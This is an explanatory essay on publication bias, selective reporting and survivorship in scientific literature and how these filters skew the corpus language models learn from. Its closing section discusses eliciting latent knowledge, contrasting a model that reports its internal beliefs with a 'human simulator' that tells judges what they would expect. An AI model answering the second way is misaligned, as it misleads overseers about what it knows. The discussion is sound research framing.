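# Publication bias and survivorship in the text that language models learn from

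## What a text predictor learns from and how the written record is filtered

A text predictor is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of documents to predict the next piece of text. The large language models behind today's chat assistants all begin as text predictors. Their training documents, called the training corpus, include web pages, books, computer code and scientific articles. This material is not a fair sample of what people have tried or found out. Researchers publish only some of their results, founders of bankrupt companies seldom write memoirs, and a few papers on any subject receive most of the citations. People now ask language models which treatments work and which experiments are worth running, so it matters how much this filtering affects the answers.

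### Learning to predict documents

Training proceeds in a great many small steps. Software first cuts each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. The usual measure of error is the average, over all the tokens in the corpus, of

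−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it.

Suppose that 1,000 abstracts in a corpus open with the same words, and that 800 of them report an improvement while 200 report no change. Given only those opening words, the model minimizes its error by giving an improvement a probability of 80%. This is true even if the treatment worked in only half of all the experiments run, because the model's error is measured only against the abstracts.

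A person gives a text predictor some text, called the prompt, and the model predicts what would follow in a document that contains it. This is called conditioning. Suppose the prompt is the name of a psychiatry journal, followed by the title "Zelotrine for major depression: a randomised controlled trial" and the word "Results". Zelotrine is an invented drug, so the corpus has no record of the trial. The model can still continue the prompt the way articles with similar headers continue, and in most of those articles the drug beats the placebo.

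Most people never use a raw text predictor. Developers first put it through post-training, which trains it further on example answers, human judgments of which answer is better, and rewards for completing tasks. A raw predictor might continue a question with three more questions, as in an exam paper, whereas a post-trained model answers it. Post-training can also change the substance of the response. If a user asks about zelotrine, an assistant might say that it knows of no such drug, or that most candidate drugs fail, yet still write up a success when the same user supplies the journal header. Post-training can also introduce its own distortions, for instance if the human judges prefer confident answers. But most of what the assistant can draw on still comes from the corpus.

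### The camera between the world and the text

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare the way a language model's training data is collected to a camera. The comparison comes from a thought experiment about a program that predicts the images from a security camera in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, even a perfect prediction of the camera's images will not reveal the theft. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that lies between events in the world and tokens in the corpus. It includes what people put on the internet, what the developers' software collects, what their quality filters keep, and how the software splits up the remaining text. By this analogy, it also includes an editor's decision to reject a paper because the drug it tested had no effect.

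A program that predicts such a camera well needs some representation of the world and of the camera. Hubinger and colleagues describe the representation of the world as a set of hidden states, which are facts that explain the text but that the model never observes directly. Given a prompt, the model in effect infers the states most likely to have produced it, then predicts the text that those states would produce next. With the zelotrine header, the hidden states include whether the drug works, how many patients took part, whether the authors dropped an awkward outcome, and whether the journal would have printed a failure.

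They call a condition of this kind an observation conditional. It fixes what a document says, but not whether the document is true. The zelotrine prompt establishes only that a text with a certain header exists. It does not establish that the drug works, that anyone ran a trial, or even that the journal published the article, since anyone can type a journal's name at the top of a page. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same problem with newspapers. Ideally, the condition would be that an article appeared on the newspaper's own site, but an ordinary prompt supplies only the newspaper's name. Developers could help by attaching web addresses and dates to the training documents, but those labels are also observations and can be wrong.

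It is unclear how well this picture fits real models. Hubinger and colleagues list several rival accounts, including one in which a language model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. They argue against another, in which the model represents only a text's writer, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to represent those too. They add that the model will probably represent remote parts of the world more coarsely, because detail there does little to improve next-token prediction. Unpublished trials are among the events most remote from the text. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether the picture still holds after post-training, though they find it plausible that post-training often works as another way of conditioning. Their own demonstrations, which prompted for a "full solution" to a research problem, used a post-trained model,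 which makes the outputs harder to interpret.

### What gets written

The publication filter is the probability that researchers write up a result and get it published, as a function of what the result was. If that probability were 40% for every result, the filter would shrink the literature without biasing it. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when the probability depends on the result's direction, size or statistical significance. *Addressing reporting biases* (Sterne, Egger and colleagues, 2017), a chapter in the handbook that medical reviewers use to summarise trials, similarly defines it as publication or non-publication that depends on the nature and direction of the results. The results left out are usually null results, which do not show the effect that the study tested for.

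The arithmetic is short. Let π be the share of all completed studies with a positive result, a the probability that a positive study reaches print, and b the same probability for the rest. Then the odds that a study in print is positive are

π/(1 − π) × a/b.

Publication multiplies the odds of a positive result by a/b, where a is the share of positive trials that journals publish and b is the share of other trials they publish. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, provide the figures for antidepressants. Companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval, so the FDA holds results that no journal published. Of 105 trials, the FDA judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials (a = 98%)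 and 25 of the others (b = 48%), so the odds of a positive result rose from about one to one among the trials to about two to one among the articles.

Survivorship bias is the distortion that arises when an observer sees only the people or projects that lasted or succeeded, whereas publication bias affects which results are reported. Charities that closed a century ago seldom left an archive that historians can visit, so histories of charity lean towards those that are still open. This can happen without anyone rejecting anything. A failed company leaves less text behind if nobody who worked there had the time or the wish to write about it. A corpus full of honest, accurate accounts by successful founders can therefore still give a badly wrong idea of how often companies succeed, because it lacks the base rate, which is the share of all cases, recorded or not, that turned out a given way.

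Published studies can also distort the record through selective reporting, in which researchers measure several outcomes and choose which to report based on the results. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, distinguish two forms. In one, a result is missing from the article or incomplete. In the other, researchers analyse the same association in several ways and report the version they prefer.

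The second form overlaps with p-hacking. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, define p-hacking as any measure that turns a non-significant p-value into a significant one, and they limit the term to work on a single dataset. A researcher might drop a few outliers, add a control variable, or keep recruiting participants until the result becomes significant. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations gave roughly that figure. Larger samples did not lower the false-positive rate, but correlated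 outcomes did, since they offer fewer separate chances of a false positive.

*The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) explains that publication bias and p-hacking have different effects on the distribution of published p-values. When researchers shelve whole studies, few p-values above 0.05 appear in print. When they p-hack, there is also an excess of values just below 0.05, because they have pushed results under that threshold. Both patterns can appear in the same literature.

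### A trial without its main outcome

These definitions fit poorly when a journal publishes a trial but not its failed main outcome. De Vries and colleagues found ten such cases among the 25 published antidepressant trials that the regulator had judged negative or questionable. The ten articles left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the main one, which made the trials look successful. With those ten included, 62 of the 77 published trials (81%) looked positive, compared with 50% of the trials in the regulator's files.

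The ten trials are cases of selective reporting. They could also be called publication bias, since a finding went unpublished because of its direction, and Leng and Leng, in *Unintended Consequences*, do count selective reporting as a form of it. Head and colleagues extend the term to p-hacking as well. De Vries and colleagues reserve "study publication bias" for studies that never appear at all. This narrower usage is better for thinking about text predictors because the two problems affect a corpus differently. An unpublished trial is missing from the corpus, while a trial with a switched outcome adds a misleading document to it. Some of the ten trials are also cases of p-hacking. Stefan and Schönbrodt put the selective reporting of outcomes first among their twelve p-hacking strategies, and the label fits wherever the authors promoted a significant secondary outcome to the headline. It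 doesn't fit where they only deleted the failed outcome, because they hid a p-value but didn't manufacture one.

The other 15 negative trials show that even a full report can mislead. The abstracts for five of them called the treatment effective, a practice researchers call spin. In one, the authors claimed a significant advantage over placebo although the p-value for the main outcome was 0.10. Five more had milder spin, and one article without an abstract mentioned a trend towards efficacy. That leaves four of the 77 articles in which the authors clearly reported that the drug had done no better than placebo in their trial.

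### What gets copied, and what the prompt selects

Besides what gets written, how often other writers repeat it can also distort the record. Citation bias is the tendency to cite or ignore a finding depending on its nature and direction, and it can occur even when every study has been published in full. In the antidepressant literature, positive trials received 92 citations on average and negative trials 32. Leng and Leng describe a more extreme case, in which the neurologist Steven Greenberg looked for the evidence that a certain protein accumulates abnormally in the muscle fibres of patients with a wasting disease. Ten early studies had tested the claim; four supported it and six did not. In 242 later papers that discussed the claim, 94% of the citations to those ten studies went to the four supportive ones.

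Each of those later papers gives a text predictor more training text that presents the claim as true. Developers usually delete duplicate documents from a corpus, but this does not remove two hundred papers that make the same claim in different words. Duplicate publication, in which researchers report one trial in several articles, has a similar effect, and Sterne and colleagues note that significant results are more likely to be published this way.

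The same model, trained on the same corpus, can give different accounts of a trial depending on the prompt. The corpus may well contain both a journal article on an antidepressant trial and an FDA review that reaches the opposite conclusion about the same trial. A prompt that begins with the journal's name makes the model more likely to continue with the article's version, while one laid out like a regulator's review favours the FDA's. A prompt can also draw on a more heavily filtered part of the record. The positive trials in the antidepressant set appeared in journals with a higher median impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, so naming a more prestigious journal in the prompt may lead to a more favourable result. Some failures were never written down, so no prompt can recover them as individual cases.

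*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) makes a related distinction between bias in the literature and its later amplification by AI systems that search for papers, summarise them and grade the summaries. Chauhan assigns these three steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of about 2.18. The multipliers are assumptions based on neighbouring research, and nobody has measured them in a working system. The model also only allows bias to grow from step to step, so it cannot represent a prompt that corrects some of it.

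It is not yet clear which of these distortions reach a model's answers, or when a prompt removes them or makes them worse. A model trained on a skewed corpus may not give skewed answers. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that language models inherit the positive slant of the literature, but concedes that this has not yet been demonstrated. Lee proposes to give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, withhold the outcomes, and see whether the models overestimate the chance of success. An overestimate alone would not identify the cause, which might be missing trials, repeated claims, post-training or the wording of the question. Lee's proposed follow-up would come closer to identifying the cause by measuring publication bias separately in several medical fields and checking whether the models' errors are largest where the bias is largest.

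## How publication bias distorts the scientific literature

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 50% power, meaning that a study of a real effect has a 50% chance of producing a significant result. A study still has a 5% chance of producing a significant result when there is no effect. The 100 true hypotheses then give 50 significant results, and the 900 false ones give 45. Suppose also that journals publish every significant result but only 1% of the null results.

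| Result | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | All tests | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50 | 45 | 95 | 95 |
| Null | 50 | 855 | 905 | about 9 |

About 91% of the 104 published papers report positive results, though only 9.5% of the tests produced them. A text predictor trained on these papers would learn to predict a positive result in nine out of ten abstracts.

Of the 95 positive results, 50 (53%) are true, and that share would be the same if journals published everything. But when journals publish only the positive results, readers don't see the other 900 or so tests, so they can't tell that a new hypothesis in this field has less than a one in ten chance of a positive result.

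Publication bias does more damage when several teams test the same false hypothesis. As with a researcher who measures many outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive grows with each test, and with 14 independent teams it reaches 51%. Readers may then see one positive paper and never hear of the 13 failures. *Publication Decisions and Their Possible Effects on Inferences* (Sterling, 1959) warned that researchers who don't know about earlier failures may repeat a study until chance produces a significant result, which a journal then prints. Sterling examined 294 articles that used significance tests in four psychology journals, and only eight reported a nonsignificant result. More than three decades later, *Publication Decisions Revisited* (Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam, 1995) reported a bias towards significant results in 11 major journals.

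The problem got its usual name from *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979). On what Rosenthal called the extreme view, journals contain the 5% of studies that came out significant by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. He proposed calculating how many filed studies it would take to overturn a published finding. Suppose ten published studies each have a z-score of 2, meaning that each estimate lies two standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves an estimate. Their combined z-score is 20/√10, or 6.3. Adding X unpublished studies with an average z-score of zero changes this to 20/√(10 + X), which drops to 1.645, the one-sided threshold for significance, when X is about 138. This calculation assumes that the filed studies average zero. If they point the other way on average, fewer would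 be enough.

### Why published effects are too large

Selecting for significance also inflates estimates of effects. Suppose that zelotrine, the invented antidepressant, lowers depression scores by 2 points more than a placebo, and that small trials estimate this difference with a standard error of 2 points. To be significant, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 3.9 points. An estimate equal to the true benefit therefore cannot be significant. About 17% of the trials will reach significance, and their estimates will average about 5 points, or 2.5 times the true benefit. This tendency of estimates selected for being large to exceed the true value is called the winner's curse, and it occurs even without misconduct or mistakes.

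If δ is the true effect measured in standard errors, the average significant estimate is

δ + φ(1.96 − δ) / [1 − Φ(1.96 − δ)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. (The formula ignores the rare estimates that are significant in the wrong direction.) With δ = 1, this gives 1 + 0.252/0.169, or about 2.5. The exaggeration shrinks quickly as power rises:

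| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| 1.96 | 50% | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | 3.15 | 1.1 times |
| 4.0 | 98% | 4.05 | almost none |

Raising the power from 17% to 80% takes about eight times as many patients, since the standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size. In the field with 1,000 hypotheses, where power is 50%, the 50 true discoveries would overstate their effects by about 40% on average. Averaging many published estimates does not remove this overstatement if they all had to pass the same threshold.

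### Studies that never appeared

Measuring publication bias requires information about unpublished studies, and one way to get it is to ask the people who ran them. Leng and Leng describe a 1987 survey in which Kay Dickersin and colleagues wrote to 318 authors of randomised trials. The 156 who replied knew of 271 unpublished trials, 178 of them completed. Of the completed, unpublished trials, 14% supported the theory under investigation, compared with 55% of the published ones. But about half of the authors didn't reply, and those who did may have remembered their trials selectively.

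A regulator's files are better evidence because companies had to submit their plans before they knew the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the matching journal articles. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues judged to convey a positive outcome, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

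The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, to be positive. Leaving trials unpublished therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and misleading articles raised it further to 94%. The journals also exaggerated the drugs' benefit by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA again judged half of them positive, and all 15 of those appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared with their disappointing results reported openly, up from 11% for the older drugs (4 of 37, which differs slightly from the 2008 count). Six never appeared. The last two appeared only in one article, which obtained a significant result by pooling their data and using a different method to handle patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues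 pooled the same two trials using the FDA's main results, the p-value was 0.27.

The published benefit was also less exaggerated for the newer drugs. In both studies the effect size is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. For the older drugs it was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files; for the newer ones it was 0.29 and 0.24. The gap for the newer drugs disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, though the agency chooses those doses partly because they did well in trials. Meanwhile, medical journals had begun to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law had made registration compulsory for many trials. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which limits the winner's curse. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major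 part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought it about anyway. De Vries and colleagues used largely the same trials, so their figures don't independently confirm these results.

In the social sciences, the closest equivalent to the FDA's files is the archive of TESS, a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, and reviewers check each design beforehand. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 of these experiments from 2002 to 2012. They classified results as strong if the researchers who ran the experiment considered most of their hypotheses supported, null if they considered few or none supported, and mixed if the results fell in between.

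| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 49% |
| Null | 48 | 65% | 21% |

Researchers never wrote up most of the null results, so no editor saw them. Among the experiments that were written up, journals published 56 of 87 with strong results and 10 of 17 with null results, and the difference was not significant. When Franco and colleagues asked why null results went unwritten, 26 researchers sent detailed replies. Fifteen thought that such a paper had no chance of publication, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Journals may still be responsible for much of this if authors correctly guess what editors would reject, but changing editorial policy won't recover papers that were never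 written.

### Positive results across the sciences

Most fields have no such list of completed studies, so researchers have to work from published papers. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, searched more than 10,000 journals for papers that claimed to "test the hypothesis", sampled them at random where there were many, and recorded whether each paper reported full or partial support for its first hypothesis. Of 2,434 papers, 84% did. The share ranged from 70% in space science to 92% in psychology and psychiatry. After allowing for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times higher in psychology and psychiatry than in space science. A journal's impact factor relative to others in its field made no significant difference to the results.

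Fanelli knew which field each paper came from when he classified it, so his expectations could have affected the counts. An assistant agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers. The fields also overlapped considerably, and physics and chemistry had higher rates of positive results than general social science.

*Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012), a later study of more than 4,600 papers, found that the share of positive results grew by over 22% between 1990 and 2007. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* reports that the share rose from 70% to 86%, and points out that the absolute number of negative results in Fanelli's data did not decline, although their share did.

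### Running the studies again

A count of positive papers doesn't show how many of their claims are right. Researchers can check the claims with replications, which test them on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April, reports the results of a large set of replications. It was part of SCORE, a programme on the credibility of research funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The researchers sampled papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and looked for claims of a positive result that rested on a statistical test. Teams then attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The median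 sample was 545, compared with 206 in the original studies.

A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that test, 151 of the 274 claims (55%) replicated. Some papers supplied several claims, and when Tyner and colleagues gave every paper equal weight, the rate was 49%. Replications found null results for another 40% of papers and significant results with the opposite pattern for 10%. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, and it fell from about 6% to about 1%.

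The replication success rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the original data with the new data, which favors the original finding because the data that produced it are counted again. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's margin of error, which also counts a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original. Rates by discipline ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but only 13 education papers had replications, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

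Some of the shrinkage would have occurred even if journals had published every study. Tyner and colleagues chose only positive claims, and results chosen for being significant will include more chance overestimates than underestimates. The same chance errors don't carry over to new data, so the new estimates tend to be closer to the truth. But this choice can't have added much, because authors and journals had already done most of the selecting. When the team recorded every result in 200 of the papers, significant or not, nearly 90% were significant.

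A rough calculation suggests that the winner's curse can explain much of the drop but probably not all of it. In simple studies of 206 people where the true correlation is 0.10, the significant estimates would average about 0.18, which is below the original median of 0.25. Smaller studies, p-hacking and claims of nonexistent effects could all have contributed to the rest, and a comparison of medians can't separate them.

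A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false. Tyner and colleagues report a median power of 99.6%, but that is the power to detect an effect as large as the original study reported. If the true correlation is only 0.10, a simple study of 545 people has about 65% power, so it would miss the effect about one time in three. The new study may also differ from the old one in a way that affects the result. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of the stimulus mattered in the original. A successful replication doesn't prove the claim true either, since both studies may share the same faulty measure.

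The invented field would have produced a similar replication rate. If its scientists reran all 95 positive studies with nearly perfect power, the 50 true claims would replicate, along with about one false claim that passed by chance both times, for a success rate of 54%. A literature in which every claim was true but most effects were small could also give a replication rate not far above 50%, so the rate doesn't show that about half of published social science is false. The papers are also at least eight years old. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) notes that journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, which may have made newer work more repeatable.

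### How much could good hypotheses explain?

A high share of positive results might also mean that scientists are good at choosing what to test. Few researchers spend two years on an idea they expect to fail, and many have run a pilot study first. Fanelli says that how often papers report positive results depends on whether the hypotheses are true, how rigorously researchers test them, and how much statistical power the studies have. He says he cannot separate these factors with his data.

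Measured publication filters partly support this view. In the invented field, a positive result was 100 times as likely to be published as a null one. Among the TESS experiments, strong results were about three times as likely to be published as null ones, and in the antidepressant trials that de Vries and colleagues examined, the ratio was about two. With a threefold filter, only about 24% of published papers in the invented field would be positive. For the same filter to produce Fanelli's 84%, about 64% of all completed studies, published or not, would have to be positive.

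In the TESS archive, 78% of completed experiments had positive results, compared with 91% of published ones, if mixed results count as positive, as partial support did for Fanelli. Most of the excess of positive results was therefore there before publication. But these studies were unusually careful, because reviewers had accepted fewer than a quarter of proposals in recent years and had required adequate statistical power. The researchers also judged their own results, which leaves room for selective reporting.

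Good hypotheses can't be the whole explanation, because a study's power limits how often it can find a positive result. Even if every hypothesis in a field were true, studies with 50% power would give positive results only half the time. To reach 92% honestly, psychologists would need at least 92% power on average and almost no false hypotheses, and Fanelli describes power in the behavioural sciences as typically low. The replications are also evidence against this explanation. If nearly all the original claims had been true, and their effects as large as reported, Tyner and colleagues should have confirmed nearly all of them. Registered reports allow a more direct comparison, since journals accept them before anyone knows the results.

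Flexible analysis probably accounts for a good part of the difference. In another part of SCORE, according to the Center for Open Science, at least five independent analysts examined the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses and found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%. Researchers who want a positive result can often find a reasonable analysis that produces one. In the antidepressant trials, misleading articles raised the apparent success rate about as much as missing ones did. Publishing every study would therefore correct only part of the distortion.

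It is hard to say which fields publication bias affects least. Space science has the lowest share of positive papers in Fanelli's sample, and he argues that researchers in the physical sciences generally have less freedom in interpreting their data. But a high share of positive results in physics or chemistry is weak evidence of bias, because measurements there are often precise enough to settle a question. A chemist who tests a rock for a compound, for example, usually gets a yes or a no. Within medicine, Turner and colleagues report that the bias was smaller for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs than for antidepressants. They found none in the trials of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the two newest antidepressants they examined.

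Publication bias can also favour null results. Leng and Leng describe a study in which Michal Kicinski and colleagues examined 1,106 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many trials) from the medical review organisation Cochrane. In meta-analyses of whether a treatment worked, significant positive results were more likely to be included. In meta-analyses of safety, results showing no evidence of harm were on average 78% more likely to be included than results showing significant evidence of harm. The literature can therefore make a treatment look more effective and safer than it is.

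## Can a predictor of biased documents hold accurate beliefs about the world?

Three numbers from the invented field with 1,000 hypotheses are easy to confuse. The field's next paper has about a 91% chance of reporting a positive result. A claim has a 53% chance of being true once a paper has reported a positive result for it. An untested hypothesis of the same kind has a 10% chance of being true. Someone who asks "Will zelotrine beat the placebo?" could want any of the three, depending on whether they have in mind the next line of an article, a drug with one positive trial, or an untested compound.

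Of these figures, training on the field's abstracts directly rewards a model only for learning that 91% of abstracts report positive results. Knowing that 53% of those positive results are true helps it predict only documents that depend on whether a claim was true, such as replication reports. Knowing that 10% of tested hypotheses are true helps only with documents that record tests regardless of outcome, such as the results pages of a trial registry. Even from those pages, the model would learn that 9.5% of tests were positive, and it would still have to allow for missed effects and false positives to work out how many hypotheses were true.

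The 53% is also an average over strong and weak papers. If all the studies in the field are the same size and all the true effects are equally large, positive claims are true about 75% of the time when the p-value is below 0.01, and 39% of the time when it is between 0.01 and 0.05. So an accurate answer about a particular claim depends on details, such as the p-value, that many readers skip.

### Would a good enough predictor work it out?

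One argument says that a strong predictor would end up with all three numbers anyway:

1. To predict documents well, a model has to represent how they come about.
2. The publication filter is part of how scientific papers come about.
3. So a strong predictor represents the world and the filter separately, and could in principle report on the world alone.

The first premise underlies the camera analogy of Hubinger and colleagues. But training scores only a model's predictions, and different internal models can produce the same predictions. A model that stores the figure of 91% predicts these verdicts as well as one that derives it from a 10% share of true hypotheses, 50% power and a hundredfold preference for positive results. The second model does better only on text that depends on those three quantities separately.

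Real corpora also include regulators' reviews, registry entries, replication reports and forum posts by doctoral students whose experiments failed. Each gives a different view of the same laboratories. A model that has to predict all of them benefits from having a single representation of what happened in the laboratory and representing separately how each kind of document distorts it. The benefit may be small, though, because journal articles and the texts that repeat them far outnumber registry entries on most subjects.

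The second premise is hard to dispute, but there are many filters, and some of them favour null results. A corpus also includes articles about publication bias, from which a model can learn that filters exist. But discounting the next trial report by the right amount is much harder than reciting Rosenthal's point about file drawers, for people as well as for models.

The two premises support the conclusion only if the documents also contain enough information to distinguish facts about the world from the effects of the filter, and sometimes they don't.

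### Two fields with the same share of positive papers

Imagine a second field that also tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 950 are true. Its studies have 96% power, and its journals publish every result. The true hypotheses give 912 positive results and the false ones give two or three, so about 91% of the field's papers are positive, as in the first field.

| | Filtered field | Unfiltered field |
|---|---|---|
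| Next paper reports a positive result | 91% | 91% |
| Claim is true, given a positive paper | 53% | 99.7% |
| Untested hypothesis proves true | 10% | 95% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem: two different accounts of the world predict the same data. Bayes' rule gives the consequence. The odds between the two accounts after seeing the data are

prior odds × P(data | filtered) / P(data | unfiltered).

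If the data consist only of verdicts, the last ratio is about 1, so a model could read a million abstracts without changing its odds.

Papers report p-values as well as verdicts, however, and the p-values differ between the two fields. In the filtered field, about 62% of the positive papers have a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with about 9% in the unfiltered one, where most effects clear the 0.05 threshold easily. The number of papers in the filtered field also drops sharply just above 0.05, because that field favors positive results a hundredfold.

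If studies vary in size, the smaller studies in the filtered field will show larger effects because of the winner's curse. In the unfiltered field, small studies will scatter more widely around the same average. Repeating the positive studies with their original sample sizes would succeed just over a quarter of the time in the filtered field and 96% of the time in the unfiltered one. A registry of every study would show directly which field was filtered, since each field would have 1,000 entries but the filtered one would have only 104 papers, compared with 1,000 in the unfiltered one.

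All of this evidence can appear in text, so a predictor could use it. It could also learn the patterns without inferring that studies are missing. To predict p-values well, a model has to learn that values just above 0.05 are rare in abstracts. But it can learn this as it learns that few shop prices end in 37 cents, without representing the missing studies.

### Recovering the filter from published results

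Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, worked out when published results are enough to recover the filter. (The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2019.) In their model, every study has a true effect θ and a result x, which chance scatters around θ in a known way. A study with result x reaches print with probability p(x). For a given true effect, the published results then follow the distribution

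f(x | θ) · p(x) / E[p | θ],

where f(x | θ) is the distribution that would appear if journals published everything, and E[p | θ] is the average publication probability for studies of that effect. Readers see only this product, and they need a way to factor it.

Replications offer one way to estimate the publication filter. Suppose researchers rerun a set of published studies with the same design. Without a filter, an original and its replication would be interchangeable, so pairs with a z-score of 2.5 in the original and 1.0 in the replication would be as common as the reverse. If they are ten times as common, journals must have been ten times as likely to publish a 2.5 as a 1.0. More generally, if p(x) is the probability that a result x is published, pairs with b in the original and a in the replication are p(b)/p(a) times as common as the reverse.

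This requires that both studies estimate the same effect and that publication depend only on the original result. The second condition would fail if journals published replications only when they contradicted a famous finding. The replication can have a larger sample than the original, as long as the estimates are roughly normally distributed and their precision is known.

The other way uses published studies of different sizes and needs no replications. Without a filter, the results of small studies should be distributed like those of large ones, but with more noise. With a filter, insignificant results are missing from the small studies, and the pattern of missing results reveals p(x). The method assumes that publication depends only on the z-score and that a study's precision is unrelated to the size of the true effect. The second assumption is more doubtful, because researchers who expect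 a small effect often plan a larger study, which would make small studies show larger effects even without a filter.

When Andrews and Kasy applied the replication method to two large projects in experimental economics and psychology, they estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The other method gave similar answers. This ratio is much higher than the threefold one in the TESS archive, but the fields, the method and the definition of a positive result all differ, so the reason is unclear. For studies of minimum wages, they found that results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant results. For studies of mass deworming and children's weight, the estimate suggested that insignificant results were more likely to be published, though it was too imprecise to rule out no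 bias at all. A model that made the same correction for publication bias across all of science would therefore misjudge some of these literatures badly.

Both methods recover the filter only up to scale. If journals threw out a random half of the papers they now print, the remaining papers would have the same distribution of results, so neither method can estimate how many studies are missing. Under the stated assumptions, though, both methods recover the distribution of true effects across all the studies researchers ran, published or not, and the base rate depends on that distribution.

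That stops working if publication depends on the truth as well as on the reported result. This can easily happen, for example if an editor rejects a paper because one of its secondary checks failed, since checks fail more often when the claim is false. Andrews and Kasy show that replications can then still reveal how likely a published claim is to be true, but not how many hypotheses were true to begin with. A field with many true hypotheses and neutral editors looks the same as a field with few true ones and editors who are good at spotting them. In the invented field, replications could still recover the 53% but not the 10%. Many forms of p-hacking cause the same problem.

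Even a perfect estimate describes only the hypotheses that somebody tested. If scientists test their most promising ideas first, the untested ones are probably worse.

Andrews and Kasy also chose their assumptions deliberately and gave their software a clean table of estimates and standard errors. Next-token training imposes none of those assumptions, so a language model would have to learn equivalent ones from whatever small improvement they made to its text predictions.

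### Holding a belief and stating it

Suppose that only one in ten hypotheses tested in a field is true, but nine in ten published abstracts report a success because of publication bias. A predictor with perfect knowledge of the field would still report a success nine times out of ten when asked to continue one of those abstracts. Skewed output is therefore weak evidence of skewed beliefs.

Researchers call the task of extracting such hidden information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem in 2021, using the story of the diamond and the screen in front of the camera. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) repeats their distinction between two kinds of model, a "direct translator" that reports what the model represents internally and a "human simulator" that reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

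The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer about a drug whose published literature is unbiased. If the drug's failed trials were never published, the human simulator gives the answer a well-read doctor would give, which is too favourable. Post-training on human ratings can't easily favour the direct translator, because most raters will have read the same journals as the doctor and may mark the more accurate answer as a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues propose working around this problem by choosing the prompt so carefully that the most likely continuation is also true.

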